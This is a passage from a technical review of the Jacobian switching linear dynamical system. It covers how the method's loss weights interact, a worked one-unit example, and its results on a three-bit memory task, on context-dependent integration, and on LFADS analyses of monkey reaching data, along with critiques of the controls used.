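| Task | Main network | $\lambda_{\text{RNN}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{JSLDS}}$ | $\lambda_e$ | $\lambda_a$ |
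|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | GRU, 100 units | 3 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Context-dependent integration | vanilla, 128 units | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Monkey reaching data | GRU, 100 units | 1 | 1 | 100 | 20 |

Smith and colleagues advise prioritizing $\lambda_e$ over everything else, because the method has no purpose if the expansion points are not close to fixed or slow points. $\lambda_a$ should be large enough to keep the trajectories close to each other, though on some tasks it conflicts with the task losses. They found that both systems did slightly better on the memory task when the network's loss had three times the weight of the surrogate's.

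They also describe two extreme settings but report no results for either. Setting $\lambda_{\text{JSLDS}}$ to 0 would suit someone who wants a more interpretable nonlinear network and does not need the surrogate to perform the task well. Setting $\lambda_{\text{RNN}}$ to 0 would suit someone who wants only a switching linear model, and $F$ would then be a compact way to store many related matrices.

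### The loss applied to one unit

The one-unit memory $x' = \tanh(2x)$ shows how these loss weights interact. At a state of 0.435, the tangents at zero and at the upper memory both predict 0.870, while the network moves to 0.701. If the network's weight stays at 2, the expansion network can still remove this error by returning 0.129, because the update around that point gives 0.701. But 0.129 is not a fixed point, and its drift is 0.123. With $\lambda_e = 100$ and $\lambda_a = 10$, the drift adds 1.5 to the loss, whereas the error from expanding at zero adds only 0.28. The loss for this single step is lowest at an expansion point of about 0.017, which is close to the true fixed point at zero but leaves about nine tenths of the error.

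Changing the network's weight is a better solution. With a weight of 1.2 instead of 2, the network still has an unstable point at zero and two memories, which move to ±0.659. The slope at zero falls from 2 to 1.2 and the slope at the memories rises from 0.166 to 0.68, so the curve bends much less between its fixed points. If the approximation switches where the tangents cross, its largest one-step error between the memories falls from 0.169 to 0.035, or from 18% of the memory's value to 5%.

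The tangent at the memory also predicts the response to pulses more accurately. Any pulse below −0.79 flips the new network's stored bit, and the tangent predicts a flip below −1.16. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 1.5, compared with 6.0 before.

The network is easier to approximate because both slopes have moved toward 1, but its memory is weaker. A pulse less than half as strong as before erases the bit, and small displacements take longer to fade. Nobody has co-trained this unit, so the example shows only which way the loss pushes the network. Smith and colleagues' three-bit memory network changed in the same direction, ending with marginally stable points where ordinary training had produced stable ones. Their co-trained integration network kept essentially the same solution as an ordinary one. Co-training therefore does not always alter the mechanism, but a co-trained network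 may not work the same way as the existing network a reader wants to understand.

### Differences from an ordinary switching model

For the memory task, with 100 units and six input values, each regime of an ordinary SLDS would have 10,700 parameters, excluding the noise covariance. The expansion network has 20,200, fewer than two such regimes, regardless of how many expansion points it produces. The linear approximation's matrices all come from the weights $\theta$, so regimes with nearby expansion points have similar matrices, whereas an ordinary SLDS has no such link between regimes.

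The user of an ordinary SLDS also has to choose the number of regimes in advance, usually by fitting several models and comparing them. The JSLDS has no such setting, and its expansion point can vary continuously. This suits a network that stores a graded quantity on a line of slow points, which an ordinary SLDS would have to divide into segments.

Smith and colleagues say that the JSLDS automatically determines how many switches a task requires. Nobody sets the number, but the loss has no term that penalizes extra expansion points. In some experiments, the expansion network returned clusters of slightly different points that defined practically the same linear system. An analyst then had to compare eigenvalues and eigenvectors within a cluster to establish that its points represented one regime. Smith and colleagues suggest that an additional penalty or a specialized architecture might reduce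 this variation.

The JSLDS lacks a noise model, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Gaussian noise allows an ordinary SLDS to assign a probability to recorded data, infer hidden states from noisy measurements, and represent uncertainty about which regime was active. The JSLDS is deterministic and produces one trajectory for each input sequence. This matters little for studying an artificial network, whose states are known exactly, but it matters more for brain recordings. For those, Smith and colleagues placed the JSLDS inside LFADS, a larger probabilistic model that infers hidden dynamics from the spikes of many neurons.

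### Linear steps and a nonlinear rule

Each step of the JSLDS is linear once its expansion point is fixed. But the expansion point depends on the state through a two-layer network, so the map from one state to the next is nonlinear. The JSLDS is therefore itself a nonlinear recurrent network, whose nonlinearity comes from the choice of regime.

The form helps most when the expansion point stays the same for many steps. The surrogate then multiplies a displacement by the same matrix each time, and the analyst can read its eigenvalues in the usual way. When the point changes at every step, the surrogate multiplies by a different matrix each time, and the separate eigenvalues may say little about the product. For example, the matrix

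$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and its transpose have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so either one used alone eventually shrinks every displacement. Used alternately, they stretch displacements along one direction by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps.

A continuum of expansion points can still be readable if they are true fixed points. Write $J$ for the recurrent Jacobian at the expansion point and $E'$ for the matrix of derivatives of the expansion network. With the input at $u^*$, the surrogate's actual response to a small change in its state is

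$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_{t-1}} = J + (I - J)\,E' + (\text{change in } J \text{ as } e_t^* \text{ moves})\,(a_{t-1} - e_t^*).$$

The analyst reads only the first term. The second term arises because moving the state also moves the expansion point. It vanishes if all nearby expansion points are true fixed points on a line. Differentiating $F(e) = e$ along the line shows that $J$ has an eigenvalue of 1 in that direction, so $I - J$ maps any movement of the expansion point along the line to zero. The third term is small when the state is close to its expansion point. Reading eigenvalues from $J$ is therefore justified on a line attractor, but becomes less reliable as the drift grows or the state moves away from its expansion point.

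The expansion network also has difficulty with isolated fixed points, because it is a continuous function and cannot jump from one to another. For some states, it must return points in between, which may not be fixed points of the recurrent network. $R_e$ may never penalize these errors, because it includes only expansion points that occur on training sequences. Smith and colleagues' statement that the function can produce a fixed point for each point in state space is therefore most likely to hold for states near those the recurrent network visits in its task.

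The switching rule is also harder to inspect than the usual alternative. In the recurrent SLDS, a version in which the continuous state influences switching, a logistic regression selects the regime. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes the result as a partition of the state space by linear boundaries, which a reader can draw, at least in two or three dimensions. The 20,200 weights of an expansion network have no such simple description. A JSLDS with eight groups of expansion points is easy to explain because the reader can list the points and ignore how $E$ computes them. If it had hundreds of unrelated points, the reader would have to reverse engineer the expansion network as well.

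For some computations, fixed points are also the wrong states to linearize around. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) linearized around approximate fixed points to study how a network accumulates evidence. For modifier words such as "not", it instead linearized the response to the next input around the state the network had reached after reading the modifier, which lies away from the fixed points. A JSLDS could represent a modifier's effect only if there were a slow point with a suitable input Jacobian for the expansion network to select, or if co-training created one. Smith and colleagues expect their approximation to fail for dynamics that switching between fixed-point linearizations cannot describe, and they propose using such failures to find the limits of the fixed-point approach.

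### A frozen network, and related methods

Someone studying an existing network would want to fix $\theta$ and train only the expansion network, by minimizing $R_e$ and $R_a$ over $\phi$. This would keep the learned switching rule without changing the network. In the one-unit example, most of the error at 0.435 would remain, because the method could no longer make the curve easier to follow. A large remaining error would then measure how poorly fixed-point linearizations describe the network as trained.

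A search of the machine-learning literature up to late 2026 found no paper that does this, no direct extension of the JSLDS, and no published critique of it. In the nearest experiment, from the original paper, Smith and colleagues started co-training from the weights of an ordinary GRU already trained on the memory task and allowed those weights to change. The fixed points still moved to the arrangement that co-training produces from scratch, so starting from trained weights did not preserve the original mechanism.

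*Latent Matters* (2026) also uses a neural network to choose a linear system at each step from the current state and action, and it includes Gaussian noise. Its matrices are weighted combinations of learned base matrices. Since they are not Jacobians of another network, the model does not approximate one, and it can explain an existing network only if someone fits it to that network's trajectories. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) for learning the latent components* (2022) also combines several linear systems. It argues that an ordinary SLDS would need a separate discrete state for every pair of consecutive time points to match this flexibility. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a survey, covers recurrent, Gaussian-process and contrastive models in its passage on switching systems. All of these models learn dynamics from data.

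The most explicit comparison is in *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (Geadah, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), whose model makes the matrices smooth functions of an observed variable, such as the direction an animal is facing. The model linearizes at observed external conditions, whereas Smith and colleagues linearize around points in state space. The switching variable in the conditionally linear model is therefore known at every step, and when the noise is Gaussian, standard algorithms can infer the hidden states exactly. Solving one linear equation, $(I - A(u))\,x^* = b(u)$, gives the fixed point for a condition $u$ without a numerical search.

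On recordings from a macaque making reaching movements, this model predicted the activity of held-out neurons better than LFADS, and its advantage was largest with only one training trial per reach direction. But it works well only where the observed condition largely determines the hidden state. Geadah and colleagues expect it to struggle on cognitive tasks with long periods of internal deliberation. The same problem arises in memory networks, where the current input may be zero whichever value the network is storing. The rule for choosing their linear regime therefore has to depend on the hidden state, as it does in the expansion network.

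## Three-bit memory: a more accurate approximation of a changed network

Smith and colleagues first tested the JSLDS on a three-bit memory task adapted from one Sussillo and Barak had used, in which the right response to an input depends on what the network already stores. The JSLDS had about one eighth of the error of fixed-point linearization applied to an ordinarily trained network. But the two errors come from different networks, because co-training changed how the network stores its bits.

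### The task

The network is a GRU with 100 units, three input channels and a linear readout to three outputs. At each step, each channel carries −1, 0 or +1, and the matching output must equal the most recent nonzero value on that channel, including the current step. Each sequence lasts 25 steps.

Each channel takes each of its three values with equal probability at every step. On average, at least one pulse arrives in 26 steps out of 27, and at least one bit has to flip in 19 of them. The probability that a channel receives no pulse for five steps in a row is only 0.4%. The task therefore tests how the network responds to pulses far more than how long it can hold a bit. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a version that tests memory more, with 100 steps and a 5% flip probability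 per step.

Smith and colleagues also recoded the inputs so that the models would not have to respond nonlinearly to them. Sussillo and Barak's network received one number per channel. Here each channel is a pair of numbers: (1, 0) for −1, (0, 0) for no pulse and (0, 1) for +1.

Suppose one channel's output stores +1. A −1 pulse must change the output by −2, and a +1 pulse must leave it unchanged. If one number $u$ represents the pulse, a linear regime changes the output by $g\,u$, so the two pulses have equal and opposite effects. With $g = 2$, the −1 pulse has the correct effect, but the +1 pulse moves the output to 3. For any $g$, the absolute errors for the two pulses add up to at least 2. The paired code gives each pulse its own column in the input matrix, so one column can change the output by −2 and the other by zero.

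The regime still has to depend on the stored value, because an output that stores −1 needs the opposite response, +2 for a +1 pulse and nothing for a −1 pulse. But once the stored bits are known, the required response is exactly linear.

Both the ordinary and the co-trained GRU received the recoded inputs, so the recoding did not directly favor either one, but it did make the task easier for a switching linear model. Unlike ordinary training, co-training also encourages a GRU to respond linearly to pulses.

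### Two errors from two networks

For the ordinary GRU, Smith and colleagues found the fixed and slow points numerically after training. They then predicted each state from the network's true previous state, using the linearization at the nearest point. The mean relative error on held-out sequences was 0.290 ± 0.021 (standard deviation over ten networks with different random initial weights). For the co-trained system, they ran the JSLDS on its own for whole sequences and compared its states with those of the co-trained GRU. The error was 0.036 ± 0.004, also over ten networks.

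In an idealized network whose eight memory states are the corners of a cube centered on the origin, and whose flips each take one step, a surrogate that always predicted no change would have a mean relative error of about 0.95. Compared with this benchmark, both approximations capture much of the movement. The benchmark would be lower if the cube were centered away from the origin, because the states would then be longer vectors.

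The rollout makes the test harder for the JSLDS because its errors carry over from step to step, while the standard linearization restarts from the true state at each step.

Co-training made the test easier because it could change the GRU until the JSLDS followed it closely, whereas the ordinary GRU was not adjusted in this way. The two errors also have different denominators, since each is divided by the length of its own network's state. The eightfold difference therefore reflects the whole procedure and doesn't show how much the learned switching rule contributes.

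Two further measurements would separate the contributions:

| Network | Choice of expansion point | Test | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRU | nearest fixed or slow point | one step | 0.290 ± 0.021 |
| Ordinary GRU, weights frozen | trained expansion network | rollout | not reported |
| Co-trained GRU | nearest fixed or slow point | one step | not reported |
| Co-trained GRU | co-trained expansion network | rollout | 0.036 ± 0.004 |

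The frozen network is the more important control. If an expansion network trained on the frozen GRU had an error near 0.04, the improvement would have come from the learned switching rule, and the surrogate would describe the ordinary GRU. If the error stayed near 0.3 or the rollouts diverged, most of the improvement would have come from changing the network.

The measurement in the third row would have taken little extra work, because Smith and colleagues had already located the co-trained GRU's fixed points numerically to check the expansion points. A low error would mean that even the nearest-point rule works on this network, and that the expansion network's main benefit is convenience.

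Flips probably account for much of the 0.290 error. Just before a flip, the ordinary GRU is usually close to the corner it is about to leave, so the nearest-point rule linearizes there. In the one-unit memory, that choice underestimated the effect of a pulse by a factor of six. A GRU's gates make its response to pulses more complicated, but the same problem could arise, and at least one bit flips in about 70% of the steps. Separate errors for steps with and without a flip would settle the question, but Smith and colleagues do not report them.

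### Eight marginally stable points

The ordinary GRU solved the task with stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of the three bits, and saddles between them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this arrangement to be very common. They trained 2,880 networks on the task, covering four architectures (the GRU among them), two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of weight regularization and 30 random seeds. To compare mechanisms, they started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where it went. The resulting graphs of transitions were very similar across architectures. However, they discarded the fewer than 10% of networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, so ordinary training may occasionally produce a different arrangement.

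The co-trained GRU has marginally stable points instead of stable corners of this kind. The expansion network returned eight clusters of these points, one for each combination of bits. At each point, typically two or three eigenvalues lay within 0.025 of 1, so a displacement along one of the corresponding directions would be between 53% and 185% of its original size after 25 steps. Smith and colleagues found the same arrangement across random initializations.

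They also searched numerically for the co-trained GRU's fixed points, without using the expansion network. The slowest points were around the same eight corners and were also marginally stable. With a looser threshold, the search found more marginally stable points between the corners, where the ordinary GRU has saddles.

The ordinary GRU had the usual arrangement on the same 25-step sequences, so the task did not cause the change. The starting weights did not cause it either, because when Smith and colleagues began co-training from the trained weights of the ordinary GRU, the network still moved to the marginally stable arrangement and the approximation improved as before. They suggest that co-training makes the stable corners less stable and the saddles less unstable until both are marginal.

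The expansion network may be part of the reason, although no experiment has tested this. For a state between two corners, it tends to return a point that is also between them, and in the ordinary GRU the fixed-point regularizer would penalize most such points. Slow points throughout this region remove that penalty. They also flatten the dynamics, so linearizations are accurate over longer distances.

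The result also qualifies the claim in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that training on the same task leads to the same fixed-point topology. The two GRUs had the same task and architecture, so the solution must also depend on the training loss.

### How a pulse flips one bit

The eight points make it possible to trace a flip through the linear system. Smith and colleagues linearized at zero input, so a pulse $u$ adds $J_{\text{inp}}\,u$ to the surrogate's state. The input Jacobian here has 100 rows and six columns. Each column is the displacement caused by one possible pulse, either −1 or +1 on one of the three channels.

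The left eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian determine how much of a displacement enters the slow directions, and so whether the displacement lasts. Smith and colleagues call the leading ones selection vectors. At each of the eight points, they multiplied the top nine of these by the input Jacobian, which gives nine numbers for each pulse. Of the six pulses, only the three that should flip a bit had numbers clearly different from zero.

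For example, suppose that the network stores −1, +1 and −1:

| Channel | Stored value | Pulse with an effect | Pulse with almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The selection vectors show only which effects of a pulse persist, but this task also requires the output to change on the same step as the pulse. Smith and colleagues therefore multiplied the three rows of the readout matrix by the input Jacobian as well. Again, only the flipping pulses produced a clear change, each in its own output. To turn a stored −1 into +1, the displacement must change that output by about 2 and the other two by about zero.

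Once the state has moved, the expansion network returns the point at the new corner. The input Jacobian is different there, so a different set of three pulses has an effect. In the example, after channel 1 flips to +1, another +1 pulse on that channel does nothing and a −1 pulse flips it back. The input Jacobian thus handles the nonlinear part of the task, which is responding to the same pulse differently depending on the stored bit.

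This explanation is compact because the effects of simultaneous pulses add within a regime, so three displacements per corner determine the response to all 27 possible inputs. The eight corners have 24 displacements in total, one for each of the one-bit transitions that Sussillo and Barak plotted for their network. In that network, however, a flip depended on whether the pulse carried the state past a saddle. A linearization at the corner does not show where the saddle is, so an analyst would also have to find the saddles and work out how trajectories pass them.

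### Which network the surrogate explains

Smith and colleagues interpret the changed fixed points as evidence that co-training can act as a regularizer, steering the network towards solutions that are well described by switching between linearizations. This helps anyone who is free to choose the network. If the co-trained GRU performs the task well enough, they can use it in place of the ordinary one and read its mechanism from eight linear systems. The paper gives no task errors for the two GRUs, so it doesn't show whether co-training reduces accuracy.

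For someone who already has a trained network, the same result is a serious objection. The surrogate accurately describes the co-trained GRU, but its explanation would mislead an analyst about how the ordinary GRU holds and changes a bit. The analyst would expect almost no restoring force at the corners, where the ordinary GRU has one, and would overlook the saddles.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they use trained networks as hypotheses about the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that if a dynamical property recurs across many architectures, researchers should expect it in brain circuits that solve the same task. That argument supports the hypothesis that the brain uses stable corners and saddles. Co-training suggests a different mechanism that can also perform the task, so behavior on ordinary trials is unlikely to distinguish the two. Researchers would need recordings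 of how neural activity recovers from a disturbance.

The data are compatible with both readings of the experiment. The regularization reading is about networks one could train, while the objection is about a network one already has. The experiment lacks a surrogate fitted to a frozen GRU, but that control matters only for the objection. Other work comes closer to it. *JEDI* fits its model to activity from a task-trained network that stays unchanged, and the model's fixed points closely resembled the network's in each of four periods of a memory task. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, do retrain the flip-flop networks they simplify, but they first rule out any simplification that would merge regions containing different fixed points.

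### What noise would do

Based on the eigenvalues, the two mechanisms should also behave differently when the state is noisy. This is an inference, since Smith and colleagues did not report a test with noise.

A stable fixed point corrects errors. *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks* (2025) describes this as the basis of memory recall in attractor networks, which return to a stored pattern from a noisy or incomplete version of it. A marginally stable point has little or no such correction. Suppose that every step adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $k$ steps the accumulated error has standard deviation

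$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\lambda^{2k}}{1-\lambda^2}},$$

which becomes $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ when $\lambda = 1$.

| Eigenvalue | After 25 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15σ | 1.15σ | 1.15σ |
| 0.975 | 3.8σ | 4.5σ | 4.5σ |
| 1 | 5σ | 10σ | 31.6σ |

If the noise in one output were 0.05 per step, an eigenvalue of 1 would give a typical error of 0.25 at the end of a 25-step sequence, which is harmless for a bit stored as −1 or +1. After 400 steps the typical error would be 1, the distance from either stored value to the midpoint between them, and the bit would be unreliable. With an eigenvalue of 0.5 the typical error would stay below 0.06, and the network would lose the bit only if a rare large disturbance pushed the state past a saddle.

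If the linear description were exact, the error would persist through new pulses. A pulse that repeats the stored value has almost no effect, so it doesn't refresh the bit. A pulse that flips the bit adds a fixed displacement, so a value that has drifted from 1 to 0.9 becomes −1.1, which keeps the error of −0.1. The real GRU could correct some of this error through its nonlinearity, and eigenvalues slightly below 1 would also correct it slowly.

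Errors in the weights can also degrade a memory. Sussillo and Barak added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights of their averaging network, which stores graded values on a sheet of slow points. The sheet stayed in roughly the same place and the state drifted along it faster, but the network still performed the task with a mean squared error below 0.01 on average. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a memory degrades gradually. In continuous-time networks, almost any small change in the dynamics destroys a continuous line or sheet of fixed points. But if surrounding states return to the line or sheet quickly enough, a slow surface remains close to the original, and the memory still works for a limited time. This theorem might not apply to the co-trained GRU, which updates in discrete steps and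 whose slow points may not form a continuous surface. Still, it suggests that a 25-step memory could tolerate small changes in the weights that would ruin a much longer one.

An averaging network has to accept this fragility because it stores graded values, but a network that stores bits can avoid it, as the ordinary GRU does. Smith and colleagues suggest that regularization towards a switching linear structure might improve robustness and generalization, and say that larger studies would have to measure this. On this task, the eigenvalues suggest that the regularization makes the network less robust, at least to noise in the state and long silent periods.

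Another test would be to use pulses of half the normal strength. Sussillo and Barak's experiment with gradually stronger pulses suggests that the ordinary GRU would settle back into one corner or the other. In the co-trained GRU, the linear description predicts that a half-strength pulse would move an output from −1 to about 0, a value the network was not trained to store. The slow points between the corners could then keep the output there for many steps.

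## Context-dependent integration and monkey reaching: many linear systems and a single one

Co-training changed how the memory network stores its bits. In the other two experiments of Smith and colleagues, the co-trained networks had much the same fixed points as ordinary ones, so the surrogate is better evidence of what ordinary training produces than it was in the memory task. On a task with two contexts, the surrogate used many linear systems, with a continuous line of expansion points for each context. On recordings from a reaching monkey, it used the same linear system at every moment of every trial.

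### Adding up one stream and ignoring the other

The first task comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), in which Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques to watch a cloud of moving colored dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main color, depending on a cue. In the prefrontal cortex, responses to the irrelevant feature were only somewhat weaker than responses to the relevant one, and the difference was too small to explain why the monkeys ignored the irrelevant feature. Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task and linearized it to see how a network could ignore an input it receives in full.

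Smith and colleagues used a vanilla network with 128 units and trials of 25 steps. Two noisy inputs represent motion and color, and two constant inputs, one on and one off, indicate the context. The output at each step must equal the running total of the relevant noisy input. Each value of a noisy input is a bias, fixed for the trial, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.125. The test trials used biases of ±0.009, ±0.02 and ±0.04.

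Over a whole trial, the strongest bias adds 1.0 to the total and the weakest adds 0.225, while the noise typically contributes 0.625. The target includes the noise, so the network has to add up every sample, not just estimate the bias. It also has to retain the sum. If the leading eigenvalue were 0.99, only 79% of the first sample would remain at the last step.

### The choice axis and the selection vector

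A line attractor can hold the running total. The right eigenvector $r$ of the recurrent Jacobian $J$ with eigenvalue 1 points along the line. Mante and colleagues call this direction the choice axis, since the position along it determines the decision. The matching left eigenvector $s$ is the selection vector. If $s$ is scaled so that $s \cdot r = 1$, a brief input that displaces the state by $i$ has the lasting effect

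$$J^k i \;\to\; (s \cdot i)\, r,$$

because all other components of the displacement decay.

A two-dimensional example shows how this lets a network ignore an input. Suppose the line attractor runs along the first coordinate. A motion pulse displaces the state by (1, 1) and a color pulse by (1, −1), whatever the context. The context changes only the recurrent Jacobian:

$$J_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{color}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

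The table follows both pulses in the motion context.

| Steps after the pulse | Motion pulse | Color pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (1.75, 0.25) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| 3 | (1.875, 0.125) | (0.125, −0.125) |
| many | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

At first, both pulses move the state by 1 along the line. The recurrent dynamics then double the effect of the motion pulse and cancel that of the color pulse. In the color context, the reverse happens. Mante and colleagues likewise found that a motion pulse moved their network's state along the line by a similar amount in either context, and only the relaxation afterwards determined whether the movement lasted.

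The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, 1 and 0.5, and the same choice axis, (1, 0). They differ in the selection vector, which is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the color context. The eigenvalues and the direction of the line are therefore not enough to distinguish the contexts. The mechanism requires a non-normal matrix. If $J$ were symmetric, its left and right eigenvectors would coincide, and the lasting effect of a pulse would be its initial movement along the line.

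### Changed dynamics or changed inputs

Context could also act on the inputs. In the example, the selection vector could stay at (1, 1) while the motion pulse arrived as (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in the color context. Either change would make its lasting effect zero. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, wrote the difference between contexts in the effect of a pulse as

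$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i + \Delta s \cdot \bar{i},$$

where a bar means the average over the two contexts and $\Delta$ the difference between them. The first term comes from changed inputs and the second from changed recurrent dynamics. They trained 1,000 networks, and most of these relied mainly on the second term. But they could also construct networks with any mixture of the two, and all of these produced average trajectories like those recorded in animals. In the seven rats they recorded from, the mechanism appeared to vary from one animal to another.

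How much of the context's effect is attributed to the recurrent dynamics and how much to the inputs depends on the coordinates used for linearization. Write the vanilla network as $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + B u_t + c)$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh at a fixed point. In terms of $h$, the recurrent Jacobian is $DW$ and the input Jacobian is $DB$. In terms of the values before the tanh, they are $WD$ and $B$. Context changes $D$ by moving units to flatter or steeper parts of tanh. It therefore alters both Jacobians in the $h$ coordinates, but can alter only the recurrent Jacobian in the pre-tanh coordinates. The lasting effect of an input is the same in both, because the selection vector in the pre-tanh coordinates is $D$ times the one in the $h$ coordinates.

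Pagan and colleagues point out that the 2013 analysis used the second description, which could not have revealed changed inputs. They repeated it with the first and still found that trained networks mostly change their selection vector. The JSLDS uses the first description because it linearizes the update of $h$, and its input Jacobian can therefore change with context. However, Smith and colleagues took the motion and color axes from the raw input weights, the columns of $B$, so their plots of the selection vectors against these axes leave out any selection that happens through $D$.

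### How many regimes the lines contain

The co-trained system reproduced the main features of the 2013 account. In each context, one mode had an eigenvalue of 1 and the others decayed quickly. The expansion points formed one line for motion trials and another for color trials. The two lines never exist at the same time because each requires a different context input. The surrogate's state moved along the choice axis in proportion to the bias of the relevant stream, while the bias of the other stream did not affect the choice. The selection vectors were strongly aligned with the relevant input axis and nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

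Moving the expansion point along a line of true fixed points does not by itself change the surrogate's update. If the line is straight and the Jacobian is the same everywhere on it, all of its infinitely many expansion points define one linear system. The number of regimes then equals the number of different Jacobians, however many points the expansion network returns.

The evidence suggests that two fixed linear systems come close to describing the integration network. Mante and colleagues found that the left and right eigenvectors pointed in very consistent directions along each line. Smith and colleagues averaged the leading right eigenvector over expansion points to draw the choice axis, which makes sense only if the individual vectors are similar. Neither paper reports how well two fixed systems would reproduce a whole trial, so a continuum of linear systems may still be needed where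 a line bends or units saturate.

*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) describes the 2013 network as switching between two roughly linear regimes depending on context. Two linear models fitted the monkeys' recordings about as well as a more flexible model that could have captured nonlinear dynamics. One had a separate dynamics matrix for each context, and the other had a single dynamics matrix and inputs that changed with context. The recordings therefore supported a linear description but did not show whether context changes the dynamics or the inputs. This ambiguity is smaller for an artificial network, because an analyst can compute the recurrent and input Jacobians in both contexts from the weights.

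A continuum of regimes therefore helps in interpreting a surrogate when position along it has a simple meaning, here the running total, and the Jacobians hardly change with position. The explanation then consists of one line and one selection vector per context. It omits how the weights and the context signal produce the two selection vectors, which can only be understood from the nonlinear units.

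### Why the error fell so far

Smith and colleagues report a mean relative error of 0.3854 ± 0.0378 for nearest-point linearization and 0.0091 ± 0.0004 for the JSLDS, which is about 42 times smaller. Both figures are means and standard deviations over ten networks. As in the memory task, the linearization error is a one-step error on ordinary networks, while the JSLDS error is a rollout error on co-trained networks.

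In the memory task, part of the improvement could come from the new arrangement of fixed points. Here Smith and colleagues repeated the analysis on an ordinary network and found basically the same solution, including the leading eigenvalue of 1. This is expected if co-training pushes a network toward marginal stability, since an integrating network is already marginally stable. But the similarity between the solutions makes the much smaller error harder to explain. They don't say why the error is smaller, so the following reasons are inferences.

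Networks with similar fixed points can behave differently away from them. While its inputs were on, the 2013 network moved parallel to the line attractor, at a distance proportional to the strength of the inputs. A linearization at the nearest fixed point has to extrapolate across that distance. Co-training could keep the state closer to the line, or keep the units on straighter parts of tanh, without moving the line. Smith and colleagues report only one difference between the networks, which is that the ordinary network's eigenvalues have larger imaginary parts. This suggests that some change of this kind took place. Imaginary parts do not cause errors by themselves, because a linear system can rotate, but the difference shows that the two networks differ in directions other than the choice axis.

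Such a change would add little error, because the task is linear within one context. A running total is a linear function of the stream, and the network needs its nonlinearity only to respond to the context. But in the memory task the effect of a pulse depends on the stored bit, which may be why the JSLDS error there was four times as large.

The remaining reasons concern the measurement. Standard linearization treats every slow point as a fixed point, so any drift at the points goes directly into the error, whereas the co-training loss penalizes drift. The start of a trial could also add to the error. If the state needed five steps to reach the line, a fifth of the average would come from states far from every fixed point. Plotting the error at each step would show whether this happens.

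A 39% error in the state need not make the explanation equally wrong. If most of the error lies in directions that decay quickly, it hardly affects the running total. Mante and colleagues started their network at a fixed point, applied a brief pulse and found that the linearized dynamics approximated the network's response well. A linearization that predicts whole states poorly could therefore still give the correct selection vector. Reporting the error along the selection vector separately from the rest would be more informative than reporting the total.

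### One linear system for every reach

The third experiment used simultaneous electrode recordings of 202 neurons in a brain area involved in movement. During the recordings, a monkey made reaching movements through mazes on a screen in 108 conditions. The data contain 2,296 trials of 900 milliseconds each, about 21 per condition.

Smith and colleagues analyzed these data with LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems), which infers hidden dynamics from spikes. A recurrent network, the encoder, takes the spikes of a trial as input and outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of an initial state. A second recurrent network, the generator, starts from a sample of that initial state. The model maps the generator's states to 40 factors, and the factors to a firing rate for each neuron. Training adjusts all the parts to make the observed spikes likely under these rates.

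The LFADS generator is hard to interpret because it is an ordinary nonlinear network. Smith and colleagues replaced it with a 100-unit GRU and its JSLDS, which they trained together by adding the co-training loss to the LFADS loss. After training, either the GRU or the JSLDS can produce the firing rates.

Although the expansion points varied slightly, the surrogate's eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every time step of every trial. So the surrogate had, in effect, one fixed point $e^*$ and one matrix $J$, and its state after $t$ steps was

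$$a_t = e^* + J^t (a_0 - e^*).$$

The 108 conditions differ only in the initial state $a_0$. The angles of the complex eigenvalues set how fast the state rotates. With steps of 5 milliseconds, an angle of 0.063 radians gives 2 cycles per second, or 1.8 turns during a trial.

This description is restrictive because every condition shares the same matrix, and on each trial the model must produce 40 factors over 180 time steps from the 100 numbers in its initial state. Unlike a switching model, it also predicts that the difference between the trajectories of any two reaches follows that matrix, and that a small disturbance at a given moment develops in the same way whichever reach the monkey is making.

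Smith and colleagues also trained LFADS without co-training, with the same settings, and found a single fixed point. They concluded that this model had also learned a single linear system, and that co-training had made little difference. The first conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a network with only one fixed point can still be nonlinear. For instance, the update $x' = \tanh(0.9x)$ has one fixed point, at zero, where its slope is 0.9, but it moves a state of 1 to 0.716, not 0.9. The conclusion would be well supported if linearization at the single fixed point reproduced the trajectories of this model's generator, but they do not report that test. For the co-trained pair, they show sample trials in which the surrogate closely follows the GRU, but unlike for the two synthetic tasks, they give no average error.

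### The check against jPCA

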